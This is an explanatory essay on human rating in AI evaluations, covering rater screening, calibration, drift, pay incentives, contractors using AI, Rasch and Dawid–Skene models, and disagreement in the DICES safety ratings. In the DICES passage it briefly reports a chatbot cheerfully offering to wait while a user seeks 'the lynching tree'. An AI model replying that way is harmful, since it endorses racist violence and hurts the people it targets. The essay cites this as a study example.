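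Lay raters can also be more generous than experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts on 21 components of empathy. The median weighted kappa between the two groups was 0.33, and the crowd workers gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 components.

In the 1,600 summaries that Narayanan examined, the experts' scores distinguished between the systems that wrote them, while the crowd workers' scores varied mainly with the article being summarised. Such scores can be consistent and still be useless for ranking systems. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) adds that the crowd workers did not separate the four criteria they were rating. On the consistency criterion, their alpha against the experts was −0.35, which is worse than chance.

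Crowd workers may still be good at noticing which items are hard. In the 14 text-labelling studies in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, their average alpha with the original coders was 0.199, compared with 0.329 for language models. Yet ambiguous texts affected their agreement in the same way as other annotators'. An evaluator could use crowd workers to find the items that need an expert.

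Two lay raters did much better in Ariel and Laban's study. They were given worked examples, and their scores closely matched the authors' own. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that expertise matters most when the guideline can't supply the knowledge a rater needs.

### From the screening test to the main rating

A screening test should check the skills that the criterion requires. For the rice question, candidates could look up the official limit for a named country and judge three answers against it. Every item should have a clear verdict, because a test with items without one would select people who share the evaluator's opinions. Experts recruited online need checking too, because their credentials can be hard to verify, as in CQA-Eval.

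Raters next work through practice items, giving a verdict on each and then seeing the expected verdict and the reason for it. An explanation such as "No, because the user lives in Leeds and the answer exceeds the British limit" is more useful than a bare "No" because it gives the rater a rule to apply to other items. Kraus and Kroll recommend one or more practice rounds in which raters can ask the researcher questions.

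In a calibration round, raters score the same items alone and then compare their reasons. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes one for voice assistants:

1. Three contractors who had never seen the product scored five conversations on eight criteria, without seeing one another's scores.
2. They met with a moderator, went through their disagreements criterion by criterion, and agreed on how to read the rubric where it was unclear.
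3. They scored all 209 recordings, each in a different random order, so that tiredness would not affect the same recordings for everyone.

It is important for raters to score alone before discussing the answers, because a hesitant rater may adopt a confident one's verdict. The team left its rubric unchanged and kept only informal notes of what the raters had agreed. Writing such agreements into the guideline is safer, because a fourth rater who joined later would have had little guidance.

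Ariel and Laban's manual also uses the round to look for raters who consistently score too high or too low. It tells raters that the round is not graded, which probably makes them more willing to defend an unusual score.

A rater's standards can gradually change after calibration, which is known as drift. For example, a rater who has read 300 hedged answers may stop minding hedges. To detect drift, the evaluator can include the same 20 items in the first and fourth weeks without telling the rater. If six verdicts change and all six go from No to Yes, the rater has probably become more lenient, since chance alone would produce changes that one-sided only about 3% of the time. If three change in each direction, she is inconsistent but not drifting. After finding drift, the evaluator should hold another calibration round and have her rate the recent items again. Kraus and Kroll also advise short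 tasks or small batches, because fatigue causes errors.

#### What training changes

The measured gains from training raters are mostly modest. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven raters coded models' replies on 20 attributes, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and coded a second round. Six moved closer to the verdicts of three experts, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh moved 0.9 points further away, and the researchers excluded that rater.

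*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a similar gain. Two raters trained on a single practice episode, then judged 120 episodes of AI agents at work against three criteria. On the criterion with low agreement, they agreed on 65.0% of episodes at first and 74.2% after recalibration, a gain of about 11 episodes. Cohen's kappa was still 0.31, partly because both raters answered yes most of the time. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to that imbalance, was 0.60. After both rounds, 62 of the 120 episodes still contained at least one disagreement, which the raters had to settle in a meeting.

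More rounds of calibration don't guarantee high agreement either. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations that tested conflict resolution and project management. Their kappas were between 0.45 and 0.64 even after several rounds.

In the two studies with before-and-after figures, every rater received the training, so practice alone may explain part of the gain. A better test would give the calibration meeting to a random half of the raters, then have all of them judge new items that experts have also judged. The items need to be new because raters may remember the ones they discussed. They need expert verdicts because a persuasive moderator could lead everyone to the same mistake, raising agreement but lowering accuracy.

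### Checks during the work

The simplest check is an item that tells the rater which option to pick. It catches people who aren't reading, but it can't show that those who pass judge well. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used attention checks with 468 Prolific workers who rated 900 model answers, but agreement between each worker and the average of the others had an alpha of only 0.320. The paper suggests that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or spent too little time on each task.

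Response times can also help identify raters who don't read the answers. At 250 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes over a minute to read, so a verdict after 15 seconds is suspect. Evaluators should look for repeated verdicts this fast from the same rater, since a single one may be an accidental click.

Having a rater judge the same items twice measures her consistency, or intra-rater agreement. The evaluator should compare her consistency with that of other raters on the same items, because careful raters also change their minds about ambiguous items.

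Written justifications take time, so evaluators may ask for them on only some scores. Ariel and Laban require one for every 0 or 3, the two ends of their scale. This focuses the writing on the strongest judgments, but a tired rater could avoid it by choosing 1 or 2. Asking for reasons on a random sample of all scores would remove that incentive.

#### Known answers and reasonable dissent

Evaluators also hide test items, whose verdicts they already know, among the ordinary ones. These work well when the verdict is clear. Suppose each rater judges ten test items with Yes or No verdicts and must get at least eight right to stay. A careful rater who is right 95% of the time passes about 99% of the time, and someone guessing at random passes about 5% of the time.

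Now suppose four of the ten are ambiguous, like the rice question with no country, and the evaluator's key contains only the American verdict.

| Rater | Passes with ten clear items | Passes with six clear and four ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 5% | 5% |
| Careful, reads the question as an American would | 99% | Over 99% |
| Careful, accepts both verdicts and picks either | 99% | 58% |
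| Careful, reads the question as a British person would | 99% | 0% |

The second test is no better at catching guessers, and it removes every careful rater who takes the British view. It also makes the remaining ratings look better than they are. If the original group was half British and half American, two raters picked at random would agree on the rice item about half the time. Removing the British raters would raise agreement on that item to 100% without making any rater more accurate.

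Known-answer items should come from cases where several qualified people independently reached the same verdict for the same reason. If an evaluator wants to test how raters handle doubt, the answer key should list every acceptable verdict, and the format should let raters record more than one. Raters should also be able to challenge the key, since a well-argued objection may expose a mistake in it.

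### Pay, pressure and independence

Paying raters per item rewards haste. At $1 per item, a rater who spends four minutes on each earns $15 an hour, while one who skims each in a minute earns $60. Some teams avoid this by paying raters for their time. The raters in *PRISM* (2026) came from a related research lab and did the work during their regular paid hours.

Hourly pay doesn't help if raters have too little time. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that contractors reviewing answers from Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, told Bloomberg they had to work at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote workers in Europe and the US aren't paid for their own training or for meetings. An evaluator who wants raters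 to think hard in a calibration round should pay them for it.

Pressure to match other raters encourages dishonest ratings. Suppose a British rater believes the answer "a few days" is wrong but expects 80% of her colleagues to accept it. If she earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, then by her estimate she has a 20% chance of winning it if she honestly answers No and an 80% chance if she dishonestly answers Yes. The bonus raises agreement, but it hides the dissent that would have shown the evaluator the ambiguity.

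*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) argues more broadly that instructions and accuracy scores impose the client's worldview on the people who label data, especially on platforms that give workers no way to object. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training*, describe the hidden work of removing ambiguity so that the result looks objective. Guidelines are meant to do some of this, because an evaluator who wants raters to apply British food advice has to tell them so. The objection is strongest when the client has no good reason for its preferred verdict and raters cannot report that an item supports two verdicts.

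Raters employed by the developer have a reason to favour its product, although salaried staff have less reason to rush and often know the guideline well. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants, the raters were salaried staff at the authors' company, and their task was to check an automatic grader. The conflict of interest is more serious when employees compare their company's model with a competitor's, because they may recognise their own model's style despite blinding. Having outside raters judge a random sample of the same items would show whether the employees favour their company's model.

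### OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported, citing leaked documents, that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). The ratings help train the model, but the raters face the same difficulties as they would in an evaluation.

In each task, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. The summary is useful in any evaluation with ambiguous questions, because if two raters disagree about a reply and their summaries differ, the evaluator knows that they read the question differently.

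Under one guide, an excellent reply should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help, and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Two careful raters could easily disagree about how much warmth is appropriate, although other parts of the guides may define it. The contractors choose their own tasks from a dashboard, which could leave the hard tasks to the least selective contractors.

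Contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which can include where the user lives. For the rice question, the location would settle which country's advice applies, but the summary also exposes private details to a stranger. The screen doesn't show usernames, and OpenAI filters out personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. The guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns.

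### Raters who use AI

Eight days later, on 22 September, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. Some of these projects can involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said that colleagues were caught "all the time", and another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The article relies on documents and a few anonymous interviews, so it can't show how common the practice is.

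Contractors who review other contractors' work may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They also may not use AI detectors, because OpenAI's project documents describe the detectors as unreliable. Reviewers look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, frequent em dashes and very fast work, and must not tell the rater what made them suspicious.

Higher pay may not stop raters from using AI to do their work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions reports that some assignments paid more than $50 an hour.

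Ratings are not independent if the raters consult the same AI. If three raters ask the same chatbot about the rice answer, they may all repeat its mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. An automatic grader built on that chatbot would then appear to match human judgement closely.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. The arithmetic partly supports this. If honest raters prefer the better reply 70% of the time and one rater in ten chooses at random, the overall figure falls to 68%. If that rater always reverses the honest preference, it falls to 66%. A few such raters would barely affect a clear result but could reverse a close one.

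#### How common it is, and what evaluators do about it

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written responses from crowd workers. Of these 100 researchers, 44 had seen responses that they believed came from a language model. The share of workers who use AI could be much higher or lower. The survey concerned free text, so it applies more directly to written justifications than to Yes or No ratings.

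In contrast, Prolific's own study found that chatbots are "not yet" infiltrating online survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). However, the participants all had high approval ratings on the platform. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that chatbots could infiltrate online surveys, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test its detection tool.

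Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 28 cited an AI-like writing style as a sign and 28 cited unusually fast work. About three quarters of those who had expected the problem took precautions, mostly warnings and attention checks, and about a third of this group disabled copy and paste. We can't tell from these figures whether the precautions work, because they leave out the researchers who saw no AI use, some of whom may have prevented it. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning might give some workers the idea of using AI.

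Acting on signs like these can punish honest raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and a reviewer catches 80 of them but also flags one in ten of the other 900. The reviewer would then accuse 170 people, 90 of them innocent. Raters who never learn the reason, as under OpenAI's rules, will find it hard to defend themselves.

Very fast work is a safer reason to discard ratings, because the evaluator doesn't have to prove how the rater did it. In other suspicious cases, talking briefly with the rater about a few recent items would be fairer than judging her writing style, since a rater who did the work should be able to explain her reasons. Evaluators can also let raters disclose harmless uses of a model, such as translating a comment after reaching a verdict, while still banning them from asking a model for the verdict itself.

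## Combining ratings and correcting for strict or lenient raters

Even honest, careful raters often disagree about an answer, and the evaluator has to turn their verdicts into a result. A majority vote keeps the most common verdict, and a mean averages numerical scores. A unanimity rule requires every rater to agree. In adjudication, another rater or a discussion settles each disagreement. The evaluator can also report the whole distribution, for example that 60% of raters accepted the answer and 40% rejected it.

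Every method except the last discards information. Scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 1, 5 and 5, although raters agree that the first answer is mediocre and disagree about the second. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, where 62% of people might say it does, 25% might be neutral and 13% might see a contradiction. A majority vote would record only that the sentence follows. If no verdict has a majority, evaluators can drop the item or ask another rater, according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023). Dropping it removes the kind of item on which systems may be weakest.

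### How the rule sets the standard

The rule for combining ratings also determines how strict an evaluation is. Suppose 20 of 200 answers contain an error, each rater flags an answer with an error with probability 0.8 and a sound answer with probability 0.1, and the raters' mistakes are independent.

| An answer fails if | Chance that a faulty answer fails | Chance that a sound answer fails | Share of all 200 that fail |
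|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, working alone, objects | 0.80 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Either of two raters objects | 0.96 | 0.19 | 27% |
| Both of two raters object | 0.64 | 0.01 | 7% |
| At least two of three raters object | 0.896 | 0.028 | 11% |

The true share of faulty answers is 10%, but equally accurate raters produce a failure rate from 7% to 27%, depending on the rule for combining their ratings. Failing an answer when either of two raters objects misses only about one of the 20 faulty answers, but it also fails 34 sound ones. That can be acceptable in a search for dangerous advice, particularly if somebody checks the failed answers afterwards. Requiring both raters to object fails only about two sound answers but lets seven faulty ones through.

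Readers need to know whether "unanimous" in a report means that every rater must approve an answer for it to pass, or that every rater must reject it for it to fail. Under the second rule, an answer passes with a single approval.

Calling in a third rater only when two disagree gives the same result as two-of-three voting, provided that the third is no more accurate than the others. If each rater independently catches 80% of faulty answers, the first two both catch 64% and split on another 32%. The third catches 80% of those disputed answers, which brings the total to 89.6%. A more accurate third rater would improve the verdicts on disputed answers but would never see the 4% of faulty answers that the first two both missed.

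These figures depend on the raters making different mistakes. A second rater adds little if both share a bias.

### Correcting for severity

Rater severity is a steady tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same items. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, estimates it separately from the quality of the answers. Its formula, adapted from *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), where it describes people taking a test, is

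$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \lambda_j - \delta_i - \tau_k$$

Here $P(k)$ is the chance that answer n receives score k from rater j on criterion i (test designers call a criterion an "item"). The quality of the answer is $\theta_n$, the difficulty of the criterion is $\delta_i$, and the severity of the rater is $\lambda_j$. The threshold $\tau_k$ reflects how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k. The left side is the log of the odds of score k rather than k − 1. A better answer raises these odds, while a harder criterion or a stricter rater lowers them. All the terms are in logits.

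#### A system that drew the strict rater

With only Pass and Fail, and with the difficulty and threshold set to zero, the chance of a pass is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\lambda)}}$$

Take two systems whose answers all have a quality of 1. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 passes 88% of such answers, and a strict rater with a severity of 1 passes 50%. Each system has 100 answers, but the evaluator divides them unevenly:

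| | Judged by the lenient rater | Judged by the strict rater | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 answers, 88% pass | 20 answers, 50% pass | 80% |
| System B | 20 answers, 88% pass | 80 answers, 50% pass | 58% |

System B looks much worse only because the strict rater judged most of its answers. Comparing the systems separately for each rater shows that they are equal. The Rasch model extends this comparison to many raters and criteria at once.

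The correction needs overlap between raters. If the lenient rater had judged only system A and the strict one only system B, the pass rates would be 88% and 50%. A difference between either the systems or the raters could explain that gap. Adding the same constant to system B's quality and to its rater's severity leaves $\theta - \lambda$ unchanged, so both explanations fit the ratings equally well. If both raters judge some of the same answers, any consistent difference on those answers must come from the raters. Not every pair needs to share items, since a rater who overlaps with two colleagues can link them, but estimates become unstable when the links depend on only a few items.

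Randomly assigning answers to raters prevents much of the problem, because each system then gets a similar mix of strict and lenient raters. The overall pass rate still depends on who is on the panel. The Rasch model can't fix this, because it measures each rater's severity relative to the others. If the whole panel is too lenient about food safety, the corrected scores will also be too high.

#### Corrections in practice

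*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the Rasch model to 6,312 news-summary ratings published by OpenAI. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including human writers, on four seven-point scales. Three raters tended to be stricter than the others, and three were consistently more lenient. In the raw averages, the T5 model ranked above the other AI models. After the Rasch model corrected for differences between raters, two AI models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries.

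The new ranking is weak evidence that strict raters had distorted the old one. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so their strictness should have affected every source by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, because they could not estimate a version that included the source as a term, and separately fitted scales do not necessarily share a zero point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept.

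Their analysis of individual raters is more useful. It showed that Rater 10 was strict and tended to avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called centrality. An agreement score for the whole panel would not have shown this. Knowing it, the evaluator could retrain that rater.

Correcting for centrality requires a statistical model with separate score thresholds for each rater. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) used such a model on ratings by veterinary students, recent graduates and practising vets. Three raters scored each claim from language model answers from 1 to 5 for how much harm it could cause if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467. In the fitted model, most raters had similar overall severity but different thresholds, so one person's 3 could mean much the same as another's 4. Kartáč and colleagues concluded that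 the raters were using the scale differently rather than scoring inconsistently. They converted the ratings to a common scale using the average thresholds, but still list the low agreement as a limitation.

Low agreement between raters is less worrying when differences in strictness explain it. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that a strict rater and a lenient rater should give the same comment different scores. Correcting for strictness requires each rater to be consistent enough for a single number to describe their strictness well.

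### When a rater is strict about some subjects only

Raters may not be consistently strict or lenient. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises common versions of the many-facet Rasch model for assuming that a rater is equally severe towards everything and does not drift during the work. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, August 2026) tests the first assumption, using nine language models as the raters.

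The models answered ten questions about social media comments. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The comments came from a collection of 50,070 that 11,143 people had already labelled. Sachdeva and Boudol used the human ratings to set fixed values for how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was, then estimated how the models differed from people on that scale.

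On 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each, all nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. In this study, a "severe" rater is slow to call a comment hateful, so lower severity means being quicker to do so. The models' severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. This gap of 1.09 logits means that, for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options were about three times GPT-5.4's.

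A single figure did not fully describe any model. All nine applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but they were mostly less ready to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models took the most serious questions more literally.

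The researchers then used 5,990 comments to test whether a model's severity depended on the group a comment targeted. They added a term to the formula for each pairing of a model with one of 14 groups, and 82 of these 126 terms were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected. The more capable models generally rated comments about Black people as less hateful than expected, while the less capable ones generally rated them as more hateful.

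Subtracting each model's overall severity would not remove any of these differences. The study can't show whether the models or the people judged a group's comments more fairly, because it uses the human scores as its reference. Its figures also describe only language models, but human raters can vary in the same way. A rater who is strict about drug doses and lenient about diet, for example, would look average overall. Evaluators can check for this if each rater judges enough answers on each subject.

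Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the ten questions, which made most of the models less likely to call comments hateful. The change was significant for four of them. Redesigning the rating form partway through an evaluation may therefore change the raters' severity.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

The Rasch model suits graded scores. For separate categories, such as Yes and No, evaluators often use a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their method assumes that each item has one true verdict and that each rater has fixed error rates, which are set out in a table called a confusion matrix. For Yes and No, the table shows how often the rater gives each answer when the true verdict is Yes and when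 it is No.

Nobody knows the true verdicts, so the computer estimates them and the error rates in turn:

1. It takes the majority verdicts as provisional answers.
2. It estimates each rater's error rates against those answers.
3. It recalculates the probability of each verdict, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true verdict on item i is c is

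$$P(y_i = c \mid \text{ratings}) \propto \pi_c \prod_j A_j(x_{ij} \mid c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of all items whose true verdict is c, and $A_j(x_{ij} \mid c)$ is the probability that rater j gives the verdict $x_{ij}$ when the true verdict is c.

For example, suppose 20% of answers are faulty. Rater 1 catches 90% of faulty answers and objects to 5% of sound ones. Raters 2 and 3 each catch 60% and object to 30%. Rater 1 now objects to an answer that the other two accept. The two possibilities have these weights:

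$$\text{faulty: } 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \approx 0.029$$

$$\text{sound: } 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.020$$

The answer therefore has about a 60% chance of being faulty, even though two of the three raters accepted it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when raters have different patterns of error.

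#### Where the method fails

The multiplication is valid only if raters' errors are independent given the true verdict. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption. If most of the panel wrongly believes that reheating destroys the toxin in rice, the estimated verdicts will reflect that belief, and the one rater who knows better will appear inaccurate.

Ambiguous items violate the assumption that each item has one true verdict. If six American and four British raters judged many answers like "a few days" to rice questions that name no country, the method would settle on the American verdict and treat each British objection as an error. It would then give the British raters' objections less weight on other items, including ones that name a country.

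The Rasch model has the same weakness because it gives each answer a single quality value. The British raters would accept "one day" as readily as anyone, so they aren't stricter in general, and no severity value describes them.

Kohli tested the Dawid–Skene method on DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety. Although the raters often disagreed, the method assigned a verdict with more than 99% confidence to 92% of the conversations in one part of the collection and 98% in the other. It in effect attributed the disagreement to the raters' incompetence, estimating that they recognised unsafe conversations 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing.

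The arithmetic shows how a divided panel can produce near-certainty. If raters call 80% of unsafe conversations unsafe and 45% of safe ones, and 70 out of 100 raters call a conversation unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe are

$$\left(\frac{0.80}{0.45}\right)^{70}\left(\frac{0.20}{0.55}\right)^{30} \approx 20{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

assuming that safe and unsafe conversations are equally common. The 30 people who found it safe almost disappear from the result.

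Kohli's comparison used the full distribution of ratings as the reference, so it would favour methods that preserve disagreement. Someone who believes that every conversation has one correct verdict could reply that the method was working as intended. Kohli acknowledges this and notes that the test covered only the simplest version of the method.

More elaborate versions allow for hard items. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for how difficult an item is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. Errors on hard items should then lower a rater's estimated accuracy less. But the model still assigns each item one consensus category, which is wrong for a question with two good answers.

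### Disagreement as noise or as information

People who treat disagreement as noise want to recover the verdict that careful raters would have reached. They might take a majority vote, have raters discuss each dispute, or exclude the items raters disagree about most. They have a strong case when an answer can be checked. If two raters disagree about whether the rice answer mentions cooling, one of them has misread it, and readers would learn nothing about the system from a published 50–50 split.

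The opposing view is that some disagreement reflects real differences between people, which a single verdict hides. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues that majority voting silences minority views on subjects such as toxicity. It also argues that evaluators who chase high agreement scores tend to remove the raters or labels that differ from the rest.

A majority vote can hide an objection shared by everyone in a small group. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the raters and all its members find an answer threatening, while 30% of the other raters do. Only 37% of all raters object, so the answer passes.

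#### What the DICES ratings show

The DICES ratings are among the best evidence for the second view. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of up to five turns. Raters from a pool of 173 in the United States and India then gave 990 of these conversations 60 to 70 ratings each. All 123 members of an American pool, chosen for a mix of ages and ethnic groups, rated another 350. The researchers excluded 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as suspiciously fast ratings, which left 104 ratings for each of the 350 conversations.

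These raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other safety problems, and the researchers counted a rating as unsafe if any answer was Yes. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. This combining rule is also strict. If a rater wrongly answered Yes to a random 2% of questions, the rule would count 28% of perfectly safe conversations as unsafe.

Even so, the raters' majority verdicts were more lenient than those of Google's own safety experts. They differed on 34% of the 350 conversations, and in most of those cases (30% of the total) the experts said unsafe while the majority said safe. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company rules that the other raters didn't know. An evaluator could try flagging conversations that fewer than half the raters found unsafe, but this requires the full distribution of ratings,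 not just the majority verdicts.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) examines how ratings varied between groups of raters. In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 safe. Only 36% of White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap, which is far more plausible than a difference in how carefully the two groups rated.

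The researchers chose that conversation as an illustration, and the two groups had only 25 and 23 members. Across the whole dataset, ethnicity alone made no clear difference for most groups once other characteristics were held constant. Combinations of characteristics, such as ethnicity and gender, mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a concern. The largest differences were between phases of data collection, which used mostly different raters and, in the last phase, different conversations. Some of the variation may therefore come from how the researchers ran the study.

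The DICES ratings also contain ordinary mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by flagging those who disagreed unusually often with everyone else. That test alone could remove honest dissenters, so the researchers also read each flagged rater's responses before excluding anyone.

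#### Which view suits which evaluation

Kraus and Kroll reject the extreme position that every rating is equally valid, because some disagreement always comes from error. An evaluator who wants to learn from disagreement should therefore first use repeated ratings and items with obvious verdicts to find and remove careless work.

A single verdict suits checks of facts, calculations and compliance with a clear rule. It also suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a medical chatbot, as long as the evaluator states the rule for combining ratings. Keeping the full distribution of ratings is better when the criterion is offensiveness, helpfulness or acceptable risk, or when the evaluator wants to know which users a system serves badly. An evaluator who keeps the distribution should also report results by group, because the distribution alone doesn't show who objected.

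Many evaluations need a single verdict on some questions and the spread of raters' opinions on others. For example, raters can agree on whether the rice answer states the official British limit, while the evaluator keeps the spread of their opinions on whether its tone is reassuring.

### When adjudication turns one opinion into a consensus

Adjudication gives every answer a final verdict, but one influential person may decide it. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tests AI on cancer patients' records and describes itself as an evaluation against "expert consensus". Two annotators answered each question. If they disagreed, or if only one gave an answer, a senior haematologist decided the reference answer. Those decisions may well have been right, but they were one doctor's judgement rather than a consensus.

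How strict the senior colleague is can change a system's score considerably. In the earlier example, 112 of 200 answers were clearly right and 60 were doubtful. The system scores 81% if a lenient colleague passes 50 of the doubtful answers, but 61% if a strict one passes only 10. A report could present either figure as the experts' agreed result.

Discussion can have the same effect without an official adjudicator. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two political scientists labelled the arguments in a text and then met to settle their differences. They reached agreement every time and called the result a "gold standard". When they disagreed about how arguments were connected, a common kind of disagreement, they mostly adopted the view of the researcher who had used the labelling scheme for longer. That researcher may have noticed connections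 that the other missed, but their agreement doesn't show whether the less experienced researcher was persuaded or gave way.

DICES has a milder form of this problem. One expert assigned each official safety label, and a pool of five others then verified it. If the five could see the first expert's label, they may have found it easier to approve than to challenge, so the label can't be treated as six independent judgements.

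Good procedures limit how much one person can decide. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, three workers labelled each item, and a senior researcher decided only the 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) on which all three disagreed. To settle a disputed score, Ariel and Laban reread the notes on what a good answer had to contain, then exchanged their written reasons and recorded why they chose the final score. They could choose a score that neither had given.

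Adjudicators also need to be allowed to leave a dispute open. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) gave its annotators two labels for unresolved cases. "Cannot say" meant they agreed that the recording lacked the information needed to judge it, and "No consensus" meant they still disagreed after discussion. If adjudicators chose "Cannot say" for the rice question with no country, the evaluator would need to repair the question. "No consensus" on an answer's tone would be a finding worth reporting.

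Evaluators can reduce deference by hiding who gave each verdict until the adjudicator has decided. They should also publish the original ratings beside the final ones and count how often each rater's verdict prevailed. If a senior and a junior rater disagreed 60 times and the final verdict matched the senior's 54 times, the senior may have been right more often or may only have been harder to contradict. An outside expert who judged the same 60 answers without seeing either rater's verdict could help determine which explanation is right.

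## What strict evaluation costs, and how many raters each answer needs

Sending a dispute to an adjudicator adds at least one rating. Other forms of strictness also cost money, so on a fixed budget, stricter evaluation means judging fewer answers.

| Stricter step | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A longer guideline with worked examples | Fewer doubtful cases left to each rater | Drafting, pilot rounds and training |
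| Verdicts on single sentences | In CQA-Eval, better agreement on correctness | 460 seconds per answer instead of 239 |
| Experts instead of lay raters | Subtle faults that lay raters miss | Higher pay and a smaller pool of raters |
| Adjudication | A final verdict on every answer | Another rating or a meeting for each dispute |

### What stricter criteria buy

No published study seems to have had people score the same answers under both a strict and a lenient guideline, then compared how long scoring took, how often raters agreed, and how well the scores distinguished between systems. The evidence on each is only partial.

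A stricter score sometimes takes no extra rating time. NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* describes a question-answering contest in which one assessor judged all the answers to a question, about 309 on average. The assessor marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not supported by its source document, and the strict score counted unsupported answers as wrong. An evaluator with those three labels can calculate both a strict and a lenient score from the same work, although checking the source documents is the time-consuming part.

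Strict forms can make a rater more consistent without making two raters agree. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) plan to test whether language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities alike. Each author reviewed 25 groups of draft test questions against a checklist. In his first review, Aljumaily accepted nine groups that had failed a check, which the form allowed. The authors rebuilt the form so that a group passed only if it passed every check, and he reviewed all 25 again, this time without contradictions.

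The two authors agreed perfectly on checks of visible features, such as whether a dialect version was missing, but only 47% of the time on whether the wording sounded natural. They rejected or sent back nearly every group (Alseelawi accepted one and Aljumaily four), so their overall verdicts were little help in telling which groups were better.

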